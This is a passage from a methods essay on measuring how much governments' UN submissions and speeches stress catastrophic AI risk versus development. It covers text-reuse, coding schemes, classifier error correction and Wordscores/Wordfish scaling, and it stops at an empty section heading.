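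Allee and Elsig made 22,351 comparisons of trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009, counting any run of five or more identical words as a match. The agreements that Albania signed with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova in 2003 were 99 per cent the same. Canada's agreement with Peru contains schedules headed "Colombia", apparently left over from a deal Canada was negotiating at the same time. Counting only whole identical sentences as matches lowered the average overlap by only about 10 per cent. The abstract of the final paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), reports that at least a hundred agreements took 80 per cent or more of their content from one predecessor.

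It also reports that the governments that copied most were those with little capacity, which relied on templates, and powerful ones that wanted to spread their own rules. Where copying was heaviest, a country was nearly always reusing text from its own earlier agreement.

Wolfgang Alschner and Dmitriy Skougarevskiy found a similar pattern in investment treaties. Their *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com* (IISD, 2016) splits 1,628 treaties into five-character pieces and compares the sets by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Rich countries' treaties resembled one another far more than poor countries' did, which suggests that the rich side usually supplied the draft. British treaties were the most consistent, averaging over 70 per cent similarity across more than 100 treaties and 35 years. But wealth isn't the whole explanation, since Mauritius, a small state with its own investment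 policy and experts, got its preferred wording from India, Ghana and Egypt. Their longer article, *Mapping the Universe of International Investment Agreements* (2016), extended the method to over 2,100 agreements.

A similar study of submissions would probably find less copying than these figures show. Lawyers reuse treaty clauses partly because courts have already interpreted them, and no court will interpret a UN form. On the other hand, a ministry with one official and six weeks needs a template more than a trade delegation with four years does.

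### Text drafted by AI

A ministry can now have a language model write its submission. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of text that a model had written or substantially changed in 15,919 press releases by the UN's country teams, the UN staff who work in individual countries. The estimate was 3.1 per cent in early 2023, 10.1 per cent by that autumn and 13.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. In Latin America and the Caribbean it reached about 20 per cent.

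Their method gives a share for a large batch of text and does not accuse any single document. It treats the batch as a mixture,

P(x) = (1 − α) H(x) + α M(x)

where H(x) is the probability that a person would write sentence x, M(x) the probability that a model would, and α the share written by models. Researchers learn H and M from the words in texts of known origin, then look for the α that fits the batch best.

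Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of model-written text. For UN press releases, the estimate was 2.5 to 3.2 points too high every time. Correcting for this lowers the 13.7 per cent to about 10.6, and the 3.1 per cent of early 2023 to almost nothing. The method also misses model-written text that people have edited heavily, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their figures as a lower bound. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing (2025)* repeats the UN figures without extending them, so the series ends before the 2025 and 2026 consultations, when the share was presumably higher.

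Country teams aren't foreign ministries, so this is indirect evidence about submissions. Researchers also shouldn't run an AI detector on individual replies and publish a list of the ones it flags. Detectors sometimes mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI-generated text, and most governments' drafters are not native speakers.

AI drafting can make text-reuse measurements too high or too low. Two delegations that never spoke to each other may produce similar paragraphs because they asked the same model the same question, and a program would count this as copying. A delegation that does copy can easily hide it by asking a model to reword the text, though a ministry might do this only to sound fresh. For example, a model might change "bridge AI divides and promote capacity building in developing countries" to "close AI gaps and build skills across the developing world". The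 meaning is the same, but the two phrases share no three-word sequence, so their measured similarity is zero.

Model-written text also makes the topics in a reply weaker evidence of what a government thinks. A model asked for a government's views on AI will tend to list both benefits and dangers, perhaps including loss of human control. If an official deletes nothing, the reply raises a catastrophic risk that the official never thought about. Researchers could estimate this effect by giving several models the call for views with different country names, then checking which topics appear in the drafts regardless of country. A government's mention of one of those topics should count for less, and its omission of one should perhaps count for more.

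### Noise or allegiance?

Some researchers would delete copied passages before measuring anything, on the grounds that people copy mostly to save time. Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal (2019), in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, studied 348 agreements and concluded that negotiators use standard wording mainly for efficiency, and that differences in power are not systematically important. If an overworked attaché pastes three paragraphs from a resolution, those paragraphs are evidence of the attaché's workload rather than the government's views. They may also far outnumber the few sentences the ministry wrote itself and distort any score based on word counts.

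Clark and Pratt (2023) argue in *The Art of Emulation* that governments often copy on purpose, to show which side they are on. They measured how much of the text in about 10,000 economic treaties from 1944 to 2015 came from the founding documents of the Western-led order, such as the UN Charter and the Bretton Woods agreement, which set up the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. When Iran, Pakistan and Turkey created a development bank in 1995, more than 7 per cent of its charter came from the Bretton Woods agreement. Clark and Pratt argue that a government that copies gives up some freedom to write the rules it wants, but gains acceptance from Western governments and institutions.

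The states that copied most were those whose aims differed moderately from the West's, which had the most to gain from looking harmless. Clark and Pratt also ran a survey experiment with over 300 officials of leading international economic organisations. The officials viewed a hypothetical new institution more favourably, and were more willing to cooperate with it, if its treaty borrowed text from existing treaties.

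If states in the middle copy most, copied wording may be better at identifying governments that want a group's approval than governments that share its views. Clark and Pratt also regard copying as a credible signal partly because a copied treaty clause binds the states that sign it, but a submission doesn't bind the government that sends it.

The two accounts make different predictions, which researchers can test on submissions. If copying only saves time, small missions should copy most, and from whatever is nearest to hand, usually the call itself or the latest resolution. If copying shows allegiance, governments with plenty of staff should copy too, and members of rival groups should borrow from different texts on the same question. The test needs distinctive wording. In Allee and Elsig's data, the second- and third-closest treaties often overlapped almost as much as the closest one,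 which makes it hard to say where the text came from, and a phrase as common as "safe, secure and trustworthy" is impossible to trace.

Copied text can still show a government's priorities, because the delegation chose what to copy. The 2024 resolution has seven sub-paragraphs on helping developing countries, which cover infrastructure, funding, technology and skills. It also has several on identifying risks, testing systems before release and reporting incidents. If one delegation submits only four copied paragraphs of the first kind and another submits two of each, only the second has included safety. Deleting all copied text would hide this difference, so it seems better to label each copied passage with its likely source and report the results with and without those passages.

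### Small departures

Alschner and Skougarevskiy observe that treaty negotiators rarely change established wording for style, and depart from it only "where they actually want to express legal differences". If diplomats treat agreed language the same way, the most informative part of a submission may be the few words that differ from the source. The two phrases in the worked example share seven consecutive words, but "in developing countries" directs the help to poorer states, while "for all countries" would let a rich country spend it at home.

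Omitted words can matter as much. The 2024 resolution calls for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", and applies the same phrase to other kinds of sharing. Governments whose companies own the technology care about the phrase because it means that nobody has to hand anything over. Suppose a fifth of all governments want an obligation to transfer AI technology, and 60 per cent of these omit the phrase from their replies, while 5 per cent of the other governments omit it by accident. A reader who sees the omission should raise the probability that the government wants an obligation from 20 per cent to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 75 per cent. A reader who finds the phrase intact should lower it only to about 10 per cent.

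The calculation depends on how careful the drafters are. If a quarter of the other governments dropped the words through haste, the omission would raise the probability to only 38 per cent. The surrounding text can help show whether the drafters were careless. If a reply copies forty words of a resolution exactly but drops four from the middle, haste is an unlikely explanation.

Haftel, Link and Broude (2022) note in *Last Year's Model?* that governments' investment treaties commonly differ from their own templates, and the other side's demands are an obvious reason. Nobody bargains over a national submission, so where a submission departs from the text it copies, the change is more likely to be the ministry's own idea.

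Translation can make copied wording look like a departure from its source. The 2024 resolution uses "human-centric" AI, whereas English accounts of Chinese speeches often use "people-centred". This difference may come from translation rather than a deliberate preference for the collective over the individual, since Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło's English text uses both "people-centred" and "human-centeredness" for China's position. A researcher would have to compare the Chinese texts before drawing conclusions from the difference.

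Tao and Sun's summary of China's July 2026 position paper is mostly stock phrases about sovereignty, multilateralism and a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", but it also includes a proposal for a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risk of large AI models. This proposal is specific, and nothing in the stock phrases required it. It could reflect worry about AI-assisted attacks, or a wish to help write the tests that American models would have to pass.

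## How can emphasis on catastrophic risk and on development be measured?

Researchers measure emphasis by sorting the sentences of a text into categories and counting how many fall into each. The counts depend heavily on which sentences they treat as being about catastrophic risk, so they first need a *coding scheme*, instructions precise enough that two people working separately will label the same text in much the same way.

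### Units, categories and coders

The scheme has to specify the unit of text, and whole documents are the quickest to rate. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses ratings from an MIT project that scored over 1,000 laws, standards and other AI documents from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. A document had good coverage of a risk only if it discussed the risk clearly and specifically in several sentences. Iluobe and Selvan also rated whole documents, on tone, emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and, for national strategies, how concretely the text described institutions and enforcement.

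Such ratings are too coarse for a 300-word answer on a UN form, because the answer may have only one sentence about any risk. The sentence is a better unit for these answers. If a ministry asks for both data centres and safeguards against engineered viruses in one sentence, coders should split the sentence and label each half.

At least two people should then code the same sample without conferring. The share of sentences they agree on is a misleading check when a category is rare. Suppose each coder marks 18 of 200 sentences as catastrophic risk, and 12 of those are the same sentences. They agree on 188 sentences, or 94 per cent, but two people who each picked 18 sentences at random would agree on about 84 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

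κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coders' kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.63.

That is about as well as people agree with one another on a similar task. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reports on a search for AI risks in the documents of the world's largest companies. When people judged whether a passage acknowledged any risk, their kappas with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, while a language model's kappas with the same people ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. Spotting catastrophic risk is probably harder than spotting any risk. Iluobe and Selvan give no agreement statistic when they describe their method, so we can't tell how often another pair of readers would have rated Ghana's strategy "medium" instead of "medium-high".

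### Why "risk" and "safety" are poor keywords

A widely used classification from MIT sorts AI risks into seven domains, which *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) applied to press coverage:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- failures and limitations of AI systems

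Mass-casualty attacks would fall under misuse and loss of control under system failures, but both domains also include much smaller harms. A government that writes often about "risk" may mean biased hiring software or chatbots that harm children.

Speeches at the UN show that the keyword "risk" is a poor measure of emphasis on catastrophic risk. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a transcript on the internet forum LessWrong, collects the passages on AI from 25 speakers at the UN General Assembly in 2023, 23 of whom spoke for member states. Ten of the 23 used the word "risk", but only two of those ten, the United Kingdom and Singapore, clearly described a catastrophe. Israel's prime minister gave one of the starkest warnings about losing control of AI without using the word.

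Searching for more alarming keywords doesn't help much. A search of the same passages for "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophe" finds matches from Britain, Monaco and Malta. Monaco's prince called AI an existential threat, but his examples were cyberattacks on hospitals and machines that decide whom to kill. Malta's prime minister said that people shouldn't fear a catastrophe.

The word "development" poses a different problem because in AI policy it often means building AI systems, as in "development and deployment". A program that counted every use as economic development would give a text about testing models a high score for emphasis on economic development.

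### A category for catastrophe

It seems best to define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, because categories defined by cause tend to overlap. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a language model that classified a system "used for a purpose unintended by its creators" as misuse, while the people who built the classification had put it under system failures. Both answers are reasonable, and a scheme based only on scale doesn't require choosing between them.

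A workable rule is to code a sentence as catastrophic risk (R) if it refers to AI causing mass deaths, to people losing control of AI systems in a way they might not be able to reverse, or to a measure meant to address either. Development (D) covers access to AI, computing power, skills, growth and better public services. It is also useful to code other risks as O and alarm about unspecified harms as U. Coders should also record whether the speaker asserts or dismisses the danger.

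| Statement | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2023: "self-taught machines could eventually control humans" | R | loss of control |
| Singapore, 2023: AI has raised the risk of nuclear escalation | R | mass deaths through war |
| Somalia, 2023: AI poses "new and terrifying threats" | U | names no harm |
| Monaco, 2023: AI is one of the "existential threats" | U | the examples are smaller harms |
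| Malta, 2023: do not fear AI "as a coming catastrophe" | R, dismissed | mentions the danger to reject it |
| Italy, 2023: effects could be "devastating particularly for the job market" | O | severe, but not mass deaths or loss of control |
| Bangladesh, 2026: the digital divide must not become an AI divide | D | access |
| Pakistan, 2026: pacing AI must not become "gatekeeping" | R and D | pacing is a safety measure, gatekeeping is about access |

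Coders are most likely to disagree about the Pakistani sentence. Some people call for slowing AI because they worry about jobs, so the sentence should get an R only if the rest of the speech links pacing to a catastrophe.

By this rule, Britain, Israel and Singapore were the only three of the 23 governments that clearly warned of catastrophe in 2023 (R). Another five, Iceland, Monaco, Nicaragua, Somalia and the United States, used alarming language but did not name a harm of that size (U). A researcher who counted both groups would report eight worried governments, and one who counted only R would report three.

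### Dictionaries, topic models and language models

A *dictionary* is a list of words that a program counts. This method takes few resources to run, and anyone can check how it produced a result. But it counts denials and warnings alike, as the Maltese speech shows, and misses any phrasing that the dictionary's compilers did not foresee. Longer phrases such as "loss of human control" produce fewer false hits but more misses, and translation changes which phrases appear.

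A *topic model* needs no list. The usual kind, latent Dirichlet allocation or LDA, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words:

P(word w in document d) = Σₖ θ_dk φ_kw

Here θ_dk is the share of document d that belongs to topic k, and φ_kw is the probability of word w in topic k. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the program finds the shares and probabilities that best fit the texts. The program might group "skills", "training" and "infrastructure" into one topic because they often occur in the same documents. A person then reads the most probable words in each topic and names the topic.

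Topic models suit common subjects and large collections. A government's text seldom contains more than a few sentences on catastrophic risk, so the model usually groups it with privacy and human rights in a broader topic. Changing the number of topics also changes what each one contains. Iluobe and Selvan decided against topic models and trained classifiers for their 35 speeches because the collection was too small and too varied in genre, length and language to give stable results.

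With a *language-model classifier*, the researcher gives a model the coding scheme and a sentence and asks for a label, ideally with the words that justify it. The model can handle paraphrase, denial and several languages, but it may also use information about the government that isn't in the sentence. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) is about models that label from memory when the text gives too little evidence. A model trained on text about Britain's AI safety summit might code a bland British sentence as concerned with catastrophic risk, but not the same sentence from Peru. Removing country names before coding reduces this problem, though a phrase such as "the Hiroshima Process" would still identify Japan.

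Average accuracy is a poor way to check a classifier. If 5 per cent of sentences are about catastrophe, a program that labels every sentence as not about catastrophe is 95 per cent accurate. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends measuring errors separately for each category on a hand-labelled sample and checking how they affect the final result.

### The emphasis score

Let R be the number of sentences on catastrophic risk in a submission and D the number on development. A simple measure of relative emphasis is

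E = ln((R + 0.5) / (D + 0.5))

The score is 0 when the two counts are equal, positive when the risk count is higher and negative when the development count is higher. Because of the logarithm, the score is about +0.69 when the risk count is double the development count and about −0.69 when it is half. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the score defined when one of them is zero.

A submission with 6 sentences on risk and 30 on development scores ln(6.5/30.5), or −1.55. If the researcher finds that 20 of the 30 were copied from a UN resolution and drops them, the score rises to ln(6.5/10.5), or −0.48. The submission then has fewer than two development sentences for each one on risk, instead of five. Researchers should publish both scores whenever they drop copied text.

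The score is also noisy. If we treat the sentences as independent draws, its standard error is roughly

√(1/(R + 0.5) + 1/(D + 0.5))

which is 0.43 for the original counts. The plausible range then runs from about −2.4 to −0.7. Sentences in a submission aren't really independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Short texts cause a worse problem. A government that writes one sentence on development and none on risk scores ln(0.5/1.5), or −1.10, so it looks more worried than the government above, which wrote six sentences about catastrophe. A text that mentions neither subject scores 0, as if it were balanced. The standard error of 1.6 for the one-sentence reply shows that its score is unreliable, but readers of a ranking rarely look at standard errors. It is safer to print R and D next to every score and to leave out texts with fewer than, say, ten relevant sentences.

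### Correcting a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier labels 12 per cent of the sentences in a collection as catastrophic risk. People have checked a sample and found that it catches 80 per cent of the real ones (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes over 95 per cent of the others (its *specificity*). If π is the true share, the observed share p is

p = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in general form:

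π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 0.093

So the true share is about 9 per cent. Of 1,000 sentences, about 93 would belong to the category. The classifier would correctly flag 75 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the other 907, so more than a third of the sentences it flags would be errors.

False hits matter more as the category gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in a thousand belongs to the category, even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand makes about half of the hits false. With the classifier above and a true share of 1 per cent, the observed share would be nearly 6 per cent, and about 86 per cent of the hits would be false. If the observed share is below 5 per cent, the formula gives a negative number. Researchers usually replace it with zero,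 which means only that the share can't be distinguished from zero with this classifier.

The correction also magnifies noise when the classifier is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this to the correction's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. When the denominator is 0.75, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes 1.3 points in the corrected share. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.60, the denominator is 0.15 and the same error becomes nearly 7 points.

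The formula assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same across all texts, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes of its own use of the formula. Government texts probably break this assumption. Suppose 10 per cent of sentences in both polished English and translated replies are about catastrophe, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them in the English replies but only 60 per cent in the translated ones. If the formula uses the average sensitivity of 75 per cent for both groups, the corrected shares are 12.1 and 7.9 per cent, so the governments whose replies were translated appear a third less worried. Measuring the error rates separately for each group would fix this, but takes more hand-coding.

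A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, skips the error rates. Coders label a random sample of sentences, and the model labels all of them:

estimate = human share in sample + λ (model share overall − model share in sample)

If the people find 10 per cent in the sample, the model finds 13 per cent there and 12 per cent overall, and λ is 1, the estimate is 9 per cent. A smaller λ gives the model's labels less weight, and researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares several such methods with the shortcut of replacing the model's labels with human ones where those exist, which leaves the model's errors in all the other sentences.

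People who hand-code in batches are also tempted to stop once the result looks clear, but stopping then makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid no matter when the coders stop.

In a small consultation, experts need to label more than the 5 to 10 per cent of a collection that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests is typically enough. If the 31 national replies of 2025 on military AI averaged 60 sentences, 10 per cent would be 186 sentences, and perhaps nine of those would concern catastrophe. A classifier that caught seven of the nine could have a true sensitivity of about 45 to 94 per cent. Two people could read all 1,860 sentences in a few days. Models are more useful for the 1,532 submissions that the UN received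 in 2026.

Even a good correction for a model's labelling errors can fail if those errors vary with the pattern under study. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a paper on labelling online conversations, finds that neither agreement with human labels nor correction for known error rates solves this problem. It recommends using the model to choose which texts people should read and label, then drawing conclusions from the human labels.

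### What researchers have measured on AI

General Debate speeches are the most studied texts. AI came up in about 39 of them in 2023, compared with two in 2017, according to Natorski, whose figure for 2023 comes from Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023). The observatory's experts, working with an AI system, found that all digital subjects together made up 2.51 per cent of the words spoken. Of the 94 speakers who raised them, 44 talked about digital development and 6 about human rights. These counts record only whether a leader mentioned a subject, so one polite sentence counts the same as the long British passage on extinction.

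Other counts differ. *Artificial intelligence is on the world's mind* (Peltz, 2023), an Associated Press report written a day before the debate ended, gives more than 20 speakers in 2023 and three in 2017. The 2017 figures are easy to reconcile, because Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly that only two other leaders had used the term that year. The 2023 counts probably differ because they used different rules about what counts as a mention. The LessWrong transcript, with 25 speakers, may also have missed some speakers.

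Jahangir and Hendrix's round-up of September 2026 speeches quotes a few lines from each of 11 governments outside the Western AI powers and China. None of the 11 excerpts describes a catastrophe as the rule above defines it, and in several the speaker asks for access, skills or a say in the rules. Nigeria's vice-president refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate pre-emptively. The full speeches run for many minutes, and editors pick lines that stand out, so counting the excerpts would measure the editors' taste as well as the governments' views. Iluobe and Selvan rated safety as less prominent in Nigeria's and Ethiopia's earlier speeches than in each country's national strategy.

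National strategies are longer and suit topic models better. Researchers fitted LDA to 31 of them, published from 2017 to 2021, and chose three topics, which they named development, control and promotion. Control took up 39 per cent of the text, development 32 and promotion 28. Development made up over 70 per cent of the Japanese, South Korean and Russian strategies, and control over 70 per cent of the German, Dutch and Swedish ones.

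The researchers also read the strategies by hand, noted which of 13 government functions each one mentioned, and averaged the two results. The methods did not always agree. New Zealand's strategy was over 70 per cent control in the topic model but ended up in the promotion group. The hand count also favoured promotion, which covered five of the 13 functions, including training people, which appeared in every strategy. The study left out seven countries because it had no English text of their strategies. Most importantly for our question, "control" combined ethics, regulation, data and national security, so a strategy could score high on it without mentioning catastrophe. All 31 strategies came out before ChatGPT.

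In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding, at Cambridge, studied a much larger collection. They used a customised version of ChatGPT to code 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024, then drew networks of the themes. They concluded that the major international organisations' approaches complement one another more than they conflict. But 363 of the documents came from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and only 63 from the UN. Most were written on behalf of an organisation, and organisations avoid publishing their members' disagreements, so we would expect to find harmony whatever governments think. A few come from governments, such as a letter that China's ambassador sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2023.

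Turobov and colleagues had tried the method on the 63 UN documents in an earlier working paper, *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024). The model produced over 700 codes and made an error about once every 15 to 20 documents, either mislabelling a passage or making up a quotation from its own summary of the text. At that rate the full collection would contain roughly 36 to 48 errors, which a person could find by checking every quotation against the original. To check the results, they ran LDA topic modelling on the UN texts from 2019 and 2021 and got broadly similar themes. They acknowledge that LDA topics don't correspond directly to codes, so the test could not show whether the model had counted any particular code correctly.

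The most direct test of language models on AI safety documents is less encouraging. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute had five models compare the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including White House policies and a South Korean law. The models scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5 on 15 subjects, and the scores varied substantially from model to model. Three safety researchers also scored two of the pairs. Their scores mostly lay within a point of one another, while the models' scores differed from theirs by between 1 and 2 points on average.

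That is a large error on such a scale. Based on the experts' published scores, a program that answered "2" every time would have missed by about 1.1 points, so the models did little or no better than a constant guess. The test was hard in some ways, since all five models had openly available weights, one was fairly small, and they had no scored examples to learn from. But it was made easier because a different model had already extracted and sorted the relevant passages, and the experts saw the models' summaries before they scored. Rating similarity is harder than deciding whether a sentence mentions a risk, which may be why *Unmitigated?* found much better agreement.

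### Mention is not importance

Counting sentences measures how much a government talks about a subject, which may have little to do with how much it cares. In 2023 Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that many people weren't focusing on AI because the climate crisis was taking up all the oxygen. She gave AI only a few sentences, so a word count would have ranked it far below climate without showing how much it worried her. Governments also write more about benefits than risks where they have no apparent reason to seek UN funds. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that American states discussed AI's risks in far less depth than its benefits. A negative emphasis score is therefore normal for a government and is weak evidence that it is indifferent to catastrophe.

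Some diplomats think that mentioning an issue is a sign that it matters to a state. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduced a collection of UN General Debate speeches for researchers, quotes a Finnish diplomat who said the debate "reflects the issues that states consider important". Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, used the speeches from 1970 to 2016 to study which development topics states raise and why. A leader has only a few minutes to speak, so talking about AI leaves less time for other issues. Governments face less of this trade-off when they fill in a form with a separate box for each question.

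Comparisons are safer to read than levels. Suppose government i's score at time t is

E_it = s_it + h_i + q_t + noise

where s is how much it really cares about catastrophe relative to development, h is its drafting habits and q is the effect of the occasion, such as a form that invites talk of training. A single score mixes all of these. Subtracting the government's earlier score removes h, and subtracting the average change in its bloc removes q. If a government moves from −2.0 to −0.8 while its bloc moves from −1.5 to −1.2, it has shifted by 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 towards risk, relative to its partners.

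A classifier's errors also partly cancel when two shares are compared. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the false hits cancel and the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the classifier above, a true rise from 4 to 12 per cent would appear as a rise from 8 to 14. Both levels are wrong, but the direction is right and the change is too small. The counts of General Debate speeches are similar. Sources disagree by nearly a factor of two about 2023, but all show a steep rise since 2017.

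The subtraction fails if h changes, for example because a new ministry takes over the drafting, or if the occasion affects members of a bloc differently. It also can't detect concern that stays constant, because there is no change to measure, or concern that all members of a bloc share equally, because none departs from the bloc's average.

Noise is the more immediate obstacle. If each score has a standard error of 0.43, the change between two scores has a standard error of about 0.6, so the shift of 0.9 in the example could easily be chance. A researcher could be reasonably confident that a single government had changed only if its score moved by about 1.2 relative to its bloc, which means that its ratio of risk sentences to development sentences more than triples.

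## Can governments be placed on a scale by the words they use?

*Scaling* estimates a numerical position for each text from the words in it, so nobody has to label the sentences first. It has worked well on party manifestos. It has been less reliable on replies to public consultations, which are much more like governments' submissions on AI, sometimes agreeing with human readers and sometimes doing worse than a random ordering.

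Every scaling method assumes that differences in wording reflect differences in position. This is partly true of AI submissions, since a government that fears a catastrophe will probably write "pathogen" and "irreversible" more often than one that doesn't. But two governments with the same views can write differently because a defence ministry wrote one text and a telecommunications regulator wrote the other, or because one text was translated. Word counts can't separate these causes, so the researcher has to use outside knowledge.

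### Starting from texts of known position

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduces *Wordscores*, a method for placing texts on a scale by the words they use. It needs at least two reference texts whose positions the researcher knows or is willing to assume. A program scores each word by how often it occurs in each of them, then uses the word scores to place new texts.

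Suppose a researcher puts a text about development at −1 and a text about catastrophic risk at +1. "Catastrophic" appears once per thousand words in the development text and 9 times in the risk text. Someone who knew only that they had met the word in one of the two would put the chance that it was the risk text at 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9. The word's score is the average of the two positions, weighted by these chances:

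0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (+1) = 0.8

"Capacity" appears 12 times per thousand words in the development text and 4 times in the risk text, so its score is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5. If a new text uses "catastrophic" 5 times and "capacity" 15 times, and we ignore its other words, its score is

(5 × 0.8 + 15 × (−0.5)) / 20 = −0.175

which is slightly towards the development end. Laver and colleagues treat each word as a separate prediction of the text's position, and calculate a standard error from how much the predictions disagree. Here it is 0.13, so the plausible range runs from about −0.43 to +0.08 and the text may be neutral. Words in a copied paragraph aren't separate predictions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

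In a real text, every word counts toward the score, including "the" and "of". Laver and colleagues keep such words on purpose so that the method works in languages the researcher can't read. A word that is equally common in both reference texts scores 0 here. If the new text has 1,000 words and the other 980 all score 0, its score shrinks from −0.175 to −0.0035, and every other new text also ends up near the middle of the scale.

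Laver and colleagues stretch the raw scores until they are as spread out as the reference texts' scores, so a government's stretched score depends on which other governments replied. For example, three governments with raw scores of −0.175, 0.05 and 0.275 would get stretched scores of −1.36, 0.05 and 1.46. If the third government's raw score had been 0.725 instead, the first government's stretched score would be −0.93, even though that government's text had not changed. Laver and colleagues recommend always publishing the raw scores as well.

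The result also depends on the reference texts. They should use the same kind of language as the new texts, cover both ends of the scale and contain as many different words as possible. This is hard for AI submissions. Britain's 2023 speech to the General Assembly warned of catastrophe at length, but Laver and colleagues found that formal speeches and formal written texts use very different vocabularies. A researcher may not find a written government submission that is mostly about catastrophe. A safety charity's submission could be used instead, but then the scale would partly measure how much a ministry writes like a charity.

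The short length of submissions is also a problem. The British manifestos that Laver and colleagues scored were 10,000 to 30,000 words long, while a respondent who filled every box on the UN's 2026 form wrote 3,000 words.

Like the dictionaries in the previous section, Wordscores ignores what sentences mean. *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (2019) points out that texts with the same message get very different scores if they share few words, and texts with opposite messages get similar scores if they use similar words.

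### Wordfish, and what it may find instead

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts*, did away with reference texts. Their program, *Wordfish*, assumes that the number of times government i uses word j follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of λ_ij:

log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i

α_i adjusts for the length of the government's text, since words appear more often in longer texts. ψ_j adjusts for how common the word is in general. β_j measures how strongly the word separates one end of the scale from the other, and θ_i is the government's position, which the researcher wants to find. The program estimates all four from the word counts alone, by searching for the values that make those counts most likely.

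Here are three words with invented values, for two texts of the same length (α = 0).

| Word | ψ | β | Expected uses at θ = −1 | Expected uses at θ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| access | 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| catastrophic | −0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The frequency of "the" doesn't help place a text, because the word is common but has no weight. "Catastrophic" is rare, but it is over seven times as frequent at one end of the scale as at the other. If the second text were twice as long, its α would rise by 0.69 and all its expected counts would double, but its position θ would stay the same.

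Wordfish finds the single line that best accounts for the differences in word counts. Nothing in its equation refers to AI or risk, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what the line means. *Topic Scaling* (2021) notes that this line is only one of many possible hidden dimensions.

Placing speakers on a scale by their words has given unexpected results. In *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches*, Proksch and Slapin (2010) applied Wordfish to members' speeches, and the resulting positions seemed to follow the parties' views on European integration more closely than the left–right divide found in studies of votes. *Database of Parliamentary Speeches in Ireland, 1919-2013* (2017) suggests that the Wordfish scale for Irish finance ministers' budget speeches may simply have followed the state of the economy.

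The strongest pattern in AI submissions could easily be a difference in form. If the collection mixes national replies with joint statements and speeches, the scale may separate texts by genre. The α term corrects for length only if long and short texts use words in the same proportions. They usually don't, because a 300-word answer has room for principles, while a ten-page reply adds budgets, laws and programme names. Replies translated into English from Chinese, Arabic and Spanish may resemble one another because UN translators follow the same house style. Some missions write "my delegation wishes to underline" and others write "we think". Any of these differences could affect the scale more than a few sentences about catastrophe.

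Wordfish doesn't determine which end of its scale is which, because reversing the signs of every β and every θ gives exactly the same expected counts. Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, ran 17 scaling methods thousands of times on German and American political texts. For several of them, between 19 and 53 per cent of the runs swapped left and right. The usual fix is to specify beforehand that one particular text must score higher than another. A researcher who scaled each year's AI submissions separately and forgot this step might report that governments had switched sides when only the scale had flipped.

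Parschan also measured how much the researcher's choice of settings affected the results. For 13 of the 17 methods, including Wordscores and Wordfish, the settings explained less than a tenth of the leftover variation. But his measure detects only shifts that move all parties in the same direction, so the settings could still change the order of the parties, which matters when ranking governments.

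### The dispute over EU consultations

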